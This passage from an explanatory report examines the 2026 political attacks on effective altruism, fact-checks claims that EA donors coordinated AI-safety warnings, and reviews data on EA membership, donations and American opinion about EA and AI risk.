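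**Religion.** WORLD's *Spreadsheet morality*, published in 2025, set out the Christian objection that duties begin with family and extend outwards to church, neighbour and stranger. This is a real moral disagreement with the movement's founders, although someone who gives away 10% of their income still has 90% to spend closer to home. The pseudonymous conservative writer DataRepublican went further, accusing effective altruists of "spiritual rebellion" for trying to manage a future that belongs to God, but conceded that some of them are religious.

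Shrimp became the campaigners' favourite joke. DataRepublican said the research group Rethink Priorities treated three chickens, or 32 shrimp, as morally equal to one human. The group had estimated how intense an animal's best and worst experiences could be, relative to a human's. Its middle estimates were 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp, and dividing 1 by each gives DataRepublican's numbers. But the estimates describe the strength of feeling at a given moment, not the value of a life. A farmed chicken may live for six weeks and a person for 80 years, so on the same figures about 2,000 chicken lives would contain as much possible feeling as one human life. Many people would find that comparison offensive too, and Rethink Priorities warned against reading its results as ratios of worth.

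DataRepublican also made a more serious argument about probability. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else, so effective altruists never have to show how AI would kill anyone. This would be a good objection to someone who put the risk at one in a billion, but the people giving the warnings usually thought it was far higher. At odds like the 20% that Paul Christiano gave for most people dying, the risk matters even without counting future generations. DataRepublican replied that nobody can calculate such odds. That may be right, but then nobody can know that the risk is negligible either.

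### Did EA donors coordinate the warnings?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to turn the Hugging Face breach into public support for a slowdown. DataRepublican told a similar story and promised a map of the movement's network, but the essay announcing it contained no list of grants. Both are partisan sources. Some of the Review's links are accurate, while others mislead or are wrong:

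| The Stanford Review's claim | What else is known |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, which supported the employees' letter, was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | The grant is real, but the fund had closed in November 2022, over a year before his time there |
| Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, worked at an institute founded by a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford | Crawford is known for "progress studies", which promotes technological progress. In 2021 he wrote on the EA Forum to ask where his camp and EA disagreed. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI |
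| Encode AI, the letter's other supporter, received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both founded and led by Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn is the fund's main donor, but he was only one of five founders of the institute, whose best-known leader is the physicist Max Tegmark |
| Redwood Research, which investigated the breach with the testing organisation METR, received money from Coefficient Giving | Correct. Coefficient Giving published the grants |
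| Anthropic is among the largest donors to Lieu and Obernolte | Companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress. Such rankings normally add up gifts from employees and political action committees |

Shared funding is weak evidence of coordination in a field with so few large donors. If one donor funded 30 of 40 AI safety groups, and five of the 40 chosen at random commented on an accident without speaking to one another, there would be a 22% chance that the donor funded all five. The donor would almost certainly fund at least one of them. The Review also counted much looser ties, including old flatmates, former partners and accounts on the EA Forum, which anyone can open.

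The accusers' method of counting links could also be used against them. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, Sankar's employer, but this does not show that he arranged the accusers' articles. His foundation also once gave money to MIRI, the AI safety institute in Berkeley, so the same method could place him on either side.

A more reasonable question was whether METR and Redwood, whose staff had worried about such accidents for years, were neutral investigators of this one. But OpenAI had disclosed the breach five weeks before they reported, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on them.

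The strongest evidence of planning concerns Coxon, whose X account was less than a week old and had no followers when he announced his resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post. Three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest two years earlier.

Coxon had clearly arranged the interview beforehand, and he may have told Calvin and Kokotajlo about it. But people who had just read the interview could also have looked for his account. Employees who denounce their company often prepare carefully, and Kokotajlo would have been an obvious person to ask for advice. The Review offered no evidence that a donor had paid Coxon or asked him to resign.

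Parts of the effort were certainly organised. Guidelight and Encode openly supported the employees' letter, and advocacy groups try to use events that support their case. But "premeditated" does not fit well with events that began with an accident at OpenAI, and Altman and Musk did not need EA grants to endorse Amodei's call. The Review published neither messages in which donors agreed on timing with several groups nor evidence of grants that depended on joining the campaign. It would have needed evidence of this kind to show that donors directed the warnings.

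### How effective altruists replied

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay helped inspire the movement, at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column for Project Syndicate, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion its donors had given to recommended charities would save more than 340,000 lives. Singer thought the memo's author exaggerated his importance by calling him the movement's philosophical authority, and complained that the memo repeated his most controversial views on unrelated subjects without showing that they had influenced EA.

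Singer was a useful defender because he had often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, in which 61% would have prioritised present suffering and 35% long-term causes, including AI safety. He acknowledged that concern about AI had grown a great deal since then. He thought controlling AI was no longer a long-term issue, and feared that Trump would make it as partisan as climate change.

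Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory, telling AFP in November that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now", Khaleej Times reported. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

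Nobody could answer for the whole movement in September, which was a disadvantage in a political fight. The memo attacked EA through two people who rejected the label, although they had good commercial reasons to keep their distance and their early ties to the movement are well documented. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and her brother had said in interviews that he was not an effective altruist.

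Some outsiders accepted parts of both sides' arguments. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader reprinted in the Hindustan Times, called the movement admirable but dangerous. It credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress, and said Trump's allies attacked them personally because this was easier than answering their argument. But it warned that a morality of best outcomes can play down ordinary duties such as keeping promises. It also noted that effective altruists had helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic to make AI safer, and had probably sped up the AI race by creating more competitors.

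### Criticism from the left

Left-wing critics continued to criticise effective altruism after Trump attacked it. On 23 September, Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, judged the movement's excesses "far worse" than the fear of AI that Trump complained about. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who made a fuller case in The New Republic on 12 October, was worried about wealth rather than patriotism or shrimp.

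Gyauch-Lewis argued that EA gives very rich people a moral excuse. If the best action is the one that produces the largest return, a billionaire can justify almost any fortune by claiming it will produce enormous returns later. Bankman-Fried had come close to admitting this after FTX failed. Gyauch-Lewis accepted that many effective altruists are more modest and fund worthwhile projects.

It illustrated the problem with a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work. If a malaria net costs $2 and every 600 nets save one life, the same money could save about eight children a week. A strict effective altruist might conclude that the job programme is harmful, not just second best. Eight is too high, since GiveWell's estimate of about $4,300 per life saved in Nigeria would give two or three. The dilemma remains at the lower number, but the charity's donors face it whether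 or not they do the sum, because money spent on one programme cannot pay for the other.

Gyauch-Lewis had a better point about who decides how to weigh benefits. Suppose a funder can pay for research into only one kind of cancer. Counting every life equally favors diseases of older people, while counting every remaining year equally favors those of children. The funder has to choose between these rules, because the choice can't be settled by arithmetic. Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer had made a similar complaint from inside the field in 2021, and neither Singer's column nor Robinson's interview addressed it.

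This criticism has different political consequences from the White House's. Trump's allies wanted to discredit calls to regulate AI companies, but people who distrust billionaires have an additional reason to want those companies regulated, including the ones whose founders have links to EA.

### Official action

No public reports up to December 2026 describe a federal investigation, lawsuit or tax penalty against an EA charity or donor as a result of the campaign, though an investigation could have begun in secret. The known congressional inquiries in September 2026 concerned the breach itself. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

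Congress also became less likely to open a hostile inquiry after November. Democrats were due to take control in January 2027, though federal agencies would still answer to Trump. The members expected to lead two important House committees planned to investigate the Trump family's businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Democrats widen investigation into groups linked to Donald Trump jnr* (2026).

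## Membership, donations and trust inside effective altruism

Effective altruism shrank in 2023 and 2024 by most of its own measures. It had been growing again for more than a year when Trump's allies turned on it in September 2026, though some of these measures were still below their 2022 level.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pledges to give 10% of income for life | 1,390 by November | About 600 | About 900 | 1,080 | Target of about 1,500 |
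| EA Newsletter | Gaining about 290 subscribers a month before FTX fell | Losing about 150 a month | Still shrinking | Growing, past 60,000 | About 64,000 early in the year |
| Use of CEA's programmes | Near its peak | Moderate fall | Moderate fall | Up 20–25% | Goal of 10–15% growth |

### The first year after FTX

Public figures collected by an anonymous EA Forum contributor in October 2023 showed new pledges to Giving What We Can running about 70% below the previous year's rate. The fall over the whole year was somewhat smaller. In its evaluation of 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can counted about 600 new pledges in 2023, at least 57% fewer than in 2022.

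EA Funds, which pools donations and gives them out as grants, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier from its launch in 2017 until FTX's collapse. That growth ended in December 2022, the first full month after the collapse, and by September 2023 it had about 20% fewer donors than a year before. Donations in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% lower than in 2022, and would have fallen further without some unusually large gifts in September.

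Other measures held up better. Benjamin Todd wrote in April 2023 that 80,000 Hours' figures seemed unaffected by FTX's collapse, and the figures it released later showed no large effect. Attendance at EA Global, CEA's main conference series, rose in London and fell in the San Francisco Bay Area. The EA Forum had as many logged-in users in August 2023 as in August 2022, but before the collapse that number had been more than doubling each year.

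### What members told researchers

Rethink Priorities, working with CEA, surveyed the movement in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered the questions about FTX. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. About 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. The crisis had given 58% concerns about organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, but only 25% concerns about EA's principles.

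Members who cared most about global poverty were more troubled by FTX than longtermists were, and less willing to be linked with EA in public. Longtermists trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more. So FTX did less damage among members who worried about AI and other existential risks, although Bankman-Fried's money had gone mainly to their causes.

CEA's staff were less worried by these results than the anonymous analyst was. In June 2023 Ben West, its interim managing director, wrote that the crash "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much", but acknowledged that it had harmed people's mental health and their trust in leaders. The analyst saw a "broad-based and worrisome deterioration" and complained that the survey's summary had left out the 38% who were less willing to associate with EA.

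The dispute was partly about whether a 0.54-point drop in satisfaction was large. One commenter had only ever seen satisfaction scales produce averages between about 7 and 9.5, which would make the drop a big one. But individual answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.73 in the 2024 survey. If answers were similarly spread in 2022, losing 0.54 points would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 38th percentile, which is a noticeable loss of morale but far from a collapse.

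The analyst's argument from behaviour was better. Satisfaction surveys reach people already in the movement, especially the most engaged, while pledges and newsletter subscriptions depend more on newcomers, so members could stay fairly content while far fewer people joined. The survey had also closed on 1 January 2023, before Nick Bostrom's apology, the sexual misconduct case at Effective Ventures and TIME's report that EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried.

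A smaller survey the following winter supported this worry. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, reported that satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 shortly after the collapse to 6.77, and that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen a little further. Of the 398 respondents, 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged, and 41% agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership".

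The trend in satisfaction since the collapse was harder to interpret, because respondents remembered being less satisfied at the end of 2022 than people had reported at the time. Moss and colleagues thought satisfaction might have reached its lowest point during 2023, as more details came out, and then partly recovered.

Several complaints were more common among members than FTX. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 22% cited the way EA chooses its causes as a very important reason, 20% cited leadership, 19% cited diversity and inclusion, and 13% cited FTX. Only 4% cited the OpenAI board crisis, although the survey opened less than three weeks after Altman's return. The "EA coup" story apparently troubled few members, despite the harm it did in the technology industry.

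In the larger 2024 survey, satisfaction averaged 7.11, not significantly different from 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The apparent recovery from 6.77 in the winter survey may be partly due to who answered, because that survey recruited some people through a Forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, and they were less satisfied than the rest. In 2024, people who had just joined averaged 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those who had joined before 2010, so newcomers can raise the average even if nobody becomes more satisfied. About 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but people who had already left were unlikely to respond.

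### Other reasons for the decline

These figures can't show how much of the decline was due to reputation, because FTX's collapse also reduced funding. The Future Fund's promised grants disappeared in the same month that EA became notorious, and groups had less to spend on outreach and travel. The anonymous analyst suggested that a rise in people unsubscribing from the newsletter would point to disillusionment, while a fall in new sign-ups would more likely reflect reduced outreach. But CEA's public data gave only the net change in subscribers.

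The 2022 baseline was also high, because that summer's publicity for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* helped raise monthly visits to the movement's homepage from between 10,000 and 20,000 to about 50,000 in October. Some of this interest would have faded even if FTX had survived. Visits to the introductory page, which may be a better sign of interest in EA, fell in 2023 to their lowest level since 2017, but that decline may have begun in early 2022.

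By 2024, the movement's organisations were also making choices that held back growth. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in its March 2025 strategy that it had "explicitly deprioritized" growth in 2024 while it hired staff and cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%. Many of its programmes shrank only modestly, which its leaders took as a sign that demand remained. Giving What We Can attributed its slow pledge growth partly to the wider movement's slowdown and partly to its own strategy, which did not focus on pledges until early 2024.

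The best evidence of direct damage to reputation comes from EA Funds in December 2022. Over the previous five years, it had averaged 36% more donors in December, during the giving season, than in November. In 2022 it had only 6% more. Cuts to outreach probably would not have affected people who already knew where to donate so quickly. Falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies may have left some donors poorer, but the timing fits a loss of confidence better.

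By contrast, the figures for 80,000 Hours held up, even though it belonged to the same charity as CEA, had encouraged people to earn to give and had interviewed Bankman-Fried on its podcast. Perhaps its readers wanted career advice and cared little about the movement behind it. If so, the damage was greatest where people had to identify with EA, by pledging or donating through it.

### The recovery

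Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), recalled that at the start of 2025 a journalist told him they wanted to write that EA wasn't dead, but didn't have the data to support it. CEA made growth its main goal that year. CEA (2026) reported that the number of people using its programmes had grown by 20–25% at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%. Its like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%.

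The number of people exploring EA, the broadest level, grew from about 47,000 to 58,000. Most were visitors who had looked at three or more pages of the movement's website, a group that grew by about 9,000 from 2024. CEA had redesigned the site that year, so some of the increase may only reflect visitors clicking on more pages. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by just 1%, though *Moving on from the EA Forum* credits the Forum's staff with preventing a further decline after the team shrank from about five people to two.

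The growth in conference attendance is harder to discount. EA Global events drew 2,943 people in 2025, up 28%. *A Reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025) reports 1,596 attendees at that June's event, then the largest in the series. Attendance at EAGx conferences, which local organisers run, rose from 2,866 to 3,238. CEA listed this as 20% growth, but the increase is 13% by its own attendance figures.

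CEA said only that the earlier declines were moderate, so it is unclear whether this restored the 2022 level. If use of a programme fell by 10% in both 2023 and 2024, growth of 25% would bring it back to 101% of its starting level. If it fell by 15% in both years, the same growth would bring it back to only 90%. In March 2025, CEA's provisional data had suggested that the movement was smaller than at its peak but larger than in 2021.

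EA Global and EAGx together had about 6,200 attendees in 2025, counting twice anyone who went to both kinds of event. Organisers had expected about 6,000 at the 2022 conferences. The newsletter reached 60,000 subscribers for the first time in mid-2025, but only 14,535 people clicked on a link in it that year.

In 2025, 1,080 people took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, 24% more than in 2024 but still at least 22% fewer than in 2022. *GWWC's 2026 Strategy* (2026) set a target of about 1,500, which would roughly match the organization's best year. Some of the growth came from people already involved in effective altruism. Booths at EA conferences produced 151 of the new pledges, including 41 at one event in New York.

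A pledge also doesn't guarantee donations. Giving What We Can could see the donations of about 30% of its pledgers, and its surveys of those who didn't report their giving found little sign that most of them were donating. Its next review, *2025 Impact evaluation*, found that people were dropping out faster than it had thought, though those who stayed gave more over time. It estimated that a typical new pledger would give about $100,000 over a lifetime, of which roughly $15,000 would go to highly effective charities because of Giving What We Can's work. There were about 390 fewer pledges in 2023 than the average for 2024 and 2025, which on that estimate cost such charities about $6 million, far less than they lost when FTX's founders stopped being donors.

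The plans for 2026 were larger again. Solar (2026), an organiser of EA Global, wrote in May that the London conference already had more applications than the year before and would probably be the biggest yet. *Celebrating 10 Years of EAGx* (2026) listed plans for 10 EAGx conferences and at least 22 of the smaller EA Summits, up from nine summits in 2025. However, the largest EAGx remained the one in Boston in 2022, with 935 people. All these figures predate the September campaign, so they can't be used to judge its effect.

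### Money for AI safety

AI safety has no equivalent of the pledge count because the foundations, governments and companies that fund it report their spending in different ways. Judging by the partial figures, its funding seems to have suffered less than EA's recruitment. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $46 million to AI safety in 2023, more than twice the $20 million that the Future Fund had awarded for AI in 2022. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

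Some groups still lost funding in 2024, when Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped supporting several kinds of work, including that of some right-leaning AI policy groups. That December, Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, so other donors could not easily fill the gaps. But in February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on it within five months.

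Small donors mattered much less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many AI safety projects, raised about $1.3 million in the first eight months of 2023. In early 2026 it was still in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for someone to run it full-time. The Animal Welfare Fund, which had a full-time chair, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Both funds belonged to EA Funds and shared its reputation, so the difference in management probably explains much of the gap.

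The six grantmakers close to EA that Compact counted gave away $1.25 billion across all causes in 2025. In 2021, foundations aligned with EA made a little over $600 million in publicly listed grants. The two totals cover different lists of funders, but nothing in them suggests that large donors abandoned EA's causes when they abandoned its name.

### Avoiding the name

In the winter 2023–24 survey, 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 6% had permanently stopped promoting them. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that both satisfied and dissatisfied members avoided the name, but that changes such as stopping donations were common only among the dissatisfied. Many people probably avoided the name for tactical reasons.

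Some people preferred to call themselves "EA-adjacent". In April 2025 a CEA staff member mocked the habit in an April Fools' post, which became one of the most popular in the Forum's history. One job candidate told the staff member that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her CV, but felt embarrassed after reading the post and applied to CEA.

Avoiding the name can make sense for each person but still hurt the movement, which loses the people best placed to defend it. CEA also struggled to hire communications staff. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven and ended the year with three. Some candidates were nervous about the damage to EA's brand, though CEA also blamed a small pool of suitable people and the difficulty of building a team almost from scratch. Robinson had ruled out renaming CEA or turning it into an AI organisation.

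Other organisations moved away from EA for reasons that had less to do with reputation:

- **80,000 Hours** announced in April 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It argued that AGI might come within a few years. Todd had called it one of the biggest drivers of EA's growth, so the change also weakened a route into the wider movement.
- **Open Philanthropy** became Coefficient Giving that November. It said it wanted to advise more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and that people confused it with other organisations whose names began with "Open". Its old name had never mentioned effective altruism. A fresh name may still have appealed to a funder that politicians had attacked for two years, but there is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

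Reputation probably mattered more to Anthropic's leaders, because the company was selling to businesses and governments that might distrust a movement associated with Bankman-Fried. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". But the Amodeis may simply have changed their views and stopped thinking of themselves as effective altruists.

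### MacAskill's proposal

In an October 2025 Forum post called "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", MacAskill proposed that EA keep working on global health and animal welfare but also take on the neglected problems of a world with very advanced AI. Besides preventing AI systems from escaping human control, he wanted people to work on the welfare of digital minds, the danger of a small group using AI to seize power, and the effects of AI on how societies reason and make decisions. His proposal differed from the views of people who expected EA to fade away as AI safety replaced it, and of others who wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

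He thought worry about public relations had made the movement more timid since FTX, and wanted effective altruists to say openly what they believed. That would help stop people hiding their ties to EA, but it would also give critics more unusual ideas to quote, such as the "digital minds" in the memo that circulated inside the White House a year later.

The proposal also carried a risk inside the movement. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 16% of those who explained their dissatisfaction said too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for it. Members who had joined to fund malaria nets were also the most troubled by FTX.

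## What Americans know about effective altruism and think about AI risk

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism before FTX collapsed, and that was still true in spring 2025. The collapse shook people inside the movement, but it couldn't reduce the trust of people who didn't know the movement existed. Nearly everyone has some opinion about AI, so polls can show much more clearly whether the backlash changed those opinions.

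### Why 12% means 1% or 2%

The most careful data on EA come from Rethink Priorities, whose Pulse project surveys American adults about charity and the causes effective altruists favour. Rethink Priorities is close to EA and has run surveys of the movement's members with CEA. Between February and April 2025, it showed about 5,600 adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. It weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

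Most of these people probably weren't lying. They saw familiar words and assumed they had met the phrase before. Pulse therefore asked everyone who chose effective altruism whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it. The researchers then applied two standards:

- **Stringent.** The explanation clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing the most good through donations or careers, or to a person linked with the movement, including a disgraced one.
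- **Permissive.** The explanation only hinted at these ideas. This count also includes everyone who met the stringent standard.

Copied definitions did not count. Only 1–2% of adults met the permissive standard, and about 1% or fewer met the stringent one.

Even these figures may be too high, because people can guess what effective altruism means from its name. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, in April 2022, some people who said they had never heard of EA still defined it well. Others may have looked it up. About 10% of those who met the stringent standard that year also claimed to know the obscure term "gastronomic realism", compared with under 3% of all respondents. The checks can also miss people who heard of EA once and forgot what it meant, but the researchers thought overcounting was the bigger problem.

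Polls that don't check whether respondents know what effective altruism is can mislead badly. In 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with it, and 22% said yes. Of those, 81% approved of it. Many were probably approving of the words "effective" and "altruism" rather than the movement.

### Awareness from 2022 to 2025

| Rethink Priorities survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Permissive | Stringent |
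|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

The first survey took place seven months before FTX failed, and the second as Bankman-Fried's trial was beginning. The share of people who seemed to know about EA fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, but the test had also become harder. In 2022 everyone who said they had heard of EA was asked to explain it, whereas Pulse asked only those who also said they understood it. The safest reading is that awareness was low throughout and that the scandal did not make EA widely known.

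Bankman-Fried was much better known than the movement he had supported:

| Name | Earlier survey | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% (2024) | 62% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 22% (2024) | 20% |
| Sam Altman | 16% (2024) | 18% |
| FTX | 19% (2024) | 16% |
| GiveWell | 7.8% (2022) | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy | 3.6% (2022) | 4% |
| Giving What We Can | 4.1% (2022) | Under 3% |
| 80,000 Hours | 1.3% (2022) | About 1% |

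Most of these figures rest on unchecked claims, so the true ones are probably lower. In 2024 surprisingly many people claimed to know the animal charity The Humane League, and the researchers suspected that people had confused it with the Humane Society or a local animal shelter. In 2025 about as many people claimed to know William MacAskill as claimed to know a person the researchers had invented. By comparison, 63% of adults claimed to know Doctors Without Borders and 59% the Gates Foundation.

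Americans were already forgetting FTX by 2025. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI did not make him widely known, although the company was far better known than any EA charity. Specialist AI safety groups such as METR are probably no better known than GiveWell, so it is likely that few Americans had an opinion of them.

### How people who know EA rate it

Among the few people who met Pulse's standards in 2025, 65–70% had a positive view of EA and 20–28% a negative one. People who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower. Under the stringent standard, their average rating was 4.4, compared with 5.6 for people who hadn't heard of FTX. The scandal is an obvious explanation, but people who have heard of FTX may also, for example, follow business news more closely and have read other criticism of EA.

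The 2024 survey of 4,890 adults gave more direct evidence. Nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine disliked the movement. They made up more than half of the respondents who disliked it, so at most 17 did.

These nine people also distorted a comparison in *Pulse 2024*, which found that 51% of those who met the stringent standard liked EA and 38% disliked it, compared with 70% and 22% of those who met the permissive one. Anyone who mentioned FTX automatically met the stringent standard, even if they knew nothing else about EA, so the supposedly better-informed group included the people most likely to be hostile. This undermines one reader's conclusion that the more people knew about EA, the less they liked it.

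The small numbers also make the ratings very uncertain. If 1% of 5,600 people know about EA, only 56 of them can rate it. With 65% approving, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.125, or about 12 points either way.

True approval could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 77%, and weighting the answers widens the range somewhat. On the same assumption, about 49 people in the 2024 survey knew about EA, and the margin of error on a change between the two years is larger, at about 19 points. Chance alone could make approval at the stringent level appear to rise from 51% to 65%.

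Rethink Priorities would need about 700 people who know about EA in each survey to distinguish a five-point fall in approval from chance. At 1% awareness, it would have to survey 70,000 adults each time. Its existing data are much better for measuring awareness, because all 5,600 respondents count towards that figure. An estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the survey would have detected a doubling in awareness. This rules out FTX having made EA famous, but FTX could have turned one in ten admirers into critics without the survey detecting it.

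Rethink Priorities' closeness to EA does not seem to have inflated its awareness figures, since its checks produced far lower figures than YouGov's. The ratings deserve more caution, because the ones effective altruists quote usually come from a few dozen people.

In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) contrasted Trump's net approval of minus 26 with the "majority support" that EA has among people familiar with its tenets. A majority is consistent with Pulse. But Trump's rating comes from the whole country, while EA's comes from a small group that includes people who sought it out and are therefore more likely to approve of it.

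No national poll on EA appears to have come out since Trump's allies began attacking it in September 2026. That November, Khaleej Times described the movement as "once little known outside the tech world and some academic and political circles", and some of the new attention must have reached people who had never heard of it. If awareness has risen to 3% or 4%, another Pulse survey would show it clearly. A fall in approval would be harder to interpret. People who first heard of EA from a Pentagon post will probably rate it differently from people who discovered it through a book by Singer, so the average could fall even if nobody who already knew the movement changed their mind.

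### Reactions to a description of EA

Pulse also asked people who had not heard of EA what they thought of a short description of it. According to the description, effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by comparing what charities achieve for each dollar. It listed their main causes as global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, including AI. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively.

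The description was accurate but favorable. It left out FTX, billionaire donors and comparisons between shrimp and people, which probably raised approval, much as one-sided wording had shifted results in the commissioned polls on SB 1047. It is also hard to say whether 57% is high without knowing how people would respond to an equally favorable description of another charitable movement.

Approval had slipped since 2024. The overall change was small, though the survey could detect it because thousands of people had answered. The fall was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education:

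| | Positive in 2024 | Positive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

Only 10% of Republicans responded negatively in 2025, so most of those who did not approve were neutral.

These respondents had just said they did not know EA, so they were reacting to the ideas in the description, and the movement's reputation can hardly explain the fall. Trump had returned to office between the two surveys, and his administration was dismantling USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. Republicans may have become less favorable to any group that wanted to help the poor abroad, though the Pulse data can't confirm that explanation. The later attacks by David Sacks and Pete Hegseth can't have caused the fall, because they came months after the survey closed.

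### Students and graduates

Far more people know about EA in some groups than in the population as a whole. In the 2022 survey, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7% of those whose education ended at high school. About 4.1% of people educated at the top 50 universities met the stringent standard, compared with 2.6% of all adults. Awareness also rose with income, and in 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know about EA.

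Awareness of EA might average more than 10% at elite American universities, judging by Rethink Priorities' other surveys. A scandal that few Americans notice could therefore matter a great deal on the campuses where EA recruits.

Rethink Priorities surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, just after FTX failed. Of the 233 respondents who had heard of EA, 18 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported this as 1.1% of everyone surveyed. A reader pointed out that it was 7.7% of those who had heard of EA, which is a more useful measure of its reputation. Some students may also have thought less of EA because of FTX without mentioning it in their answers, and Bankman-Fried's trial was still months away.

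Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of technology investors, AI researchers or congressional staff. When CEA published the campus results in June 2023, a reader asked whether anyone planned to study the Bay Area technology scene and machine learning researchers, and the author knew of no such plans. Investors, researchers and staff were the people most likely to hear the claim that effective altruists had tried to take over OpenAI, and most likely to act on it. The evidence about their views consists of what they said and did, such as lobbying against SB 1047.

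### Opinion on AI through each episode

Opinion on AI is easier to track because the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Each survey covered at least 5,000 adults.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey |
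|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | FTX fails, OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT spreads, the pause letter, the statement on extinction |
| August 2024 | 51% | Politico's reports on AI policy staff, Altman's firing and return, most of the fight over SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | Newsom's veto, Trump revokes Biden's order |

Concern about AI had barely changed a month after FTX collapsed. It then rose by 14 points in under eight months, during which millions of people tried ChatGPT and prominent researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. Altman's firing and the attacks on SB 1047 came later, and concern hardly changed. A change of one point between surveys of this size could easily be due to chance.

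Gallup's results, from surveys with Bentley University, were less steady. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. Altman was fired between the first two surveys, so the backlash may have made people more sceptical of warnings about AI. The fall could also have come from the timing of the 2023 survey, which took place in May, when those warnings were unusually prominent, or from many people spending the following year using chatbots without coming to harm. Pew's concern figure fell by only one point over roughly the same period, which makes a strong effect from the OpenAI crisis less likely.

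Fear of extinction from AI also changed little. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in mid-2025. This is the fear most closely associated with effective altruists, so it should have fallen the most if their loss of reputation had discredited warnings about AI.

The polls can't show what would have happened without the backlash. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, and concern might have kept rising if nobody had mocked the people giving the warnings. But Pew's figure stayed within two points for two years, so the backlash would have had to lower concern by almost exactly as much as the advances in AI raised it. A simpler explanation is that most people never connected AI with effective altruism.

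### Why the 2026 polls seem to disagree

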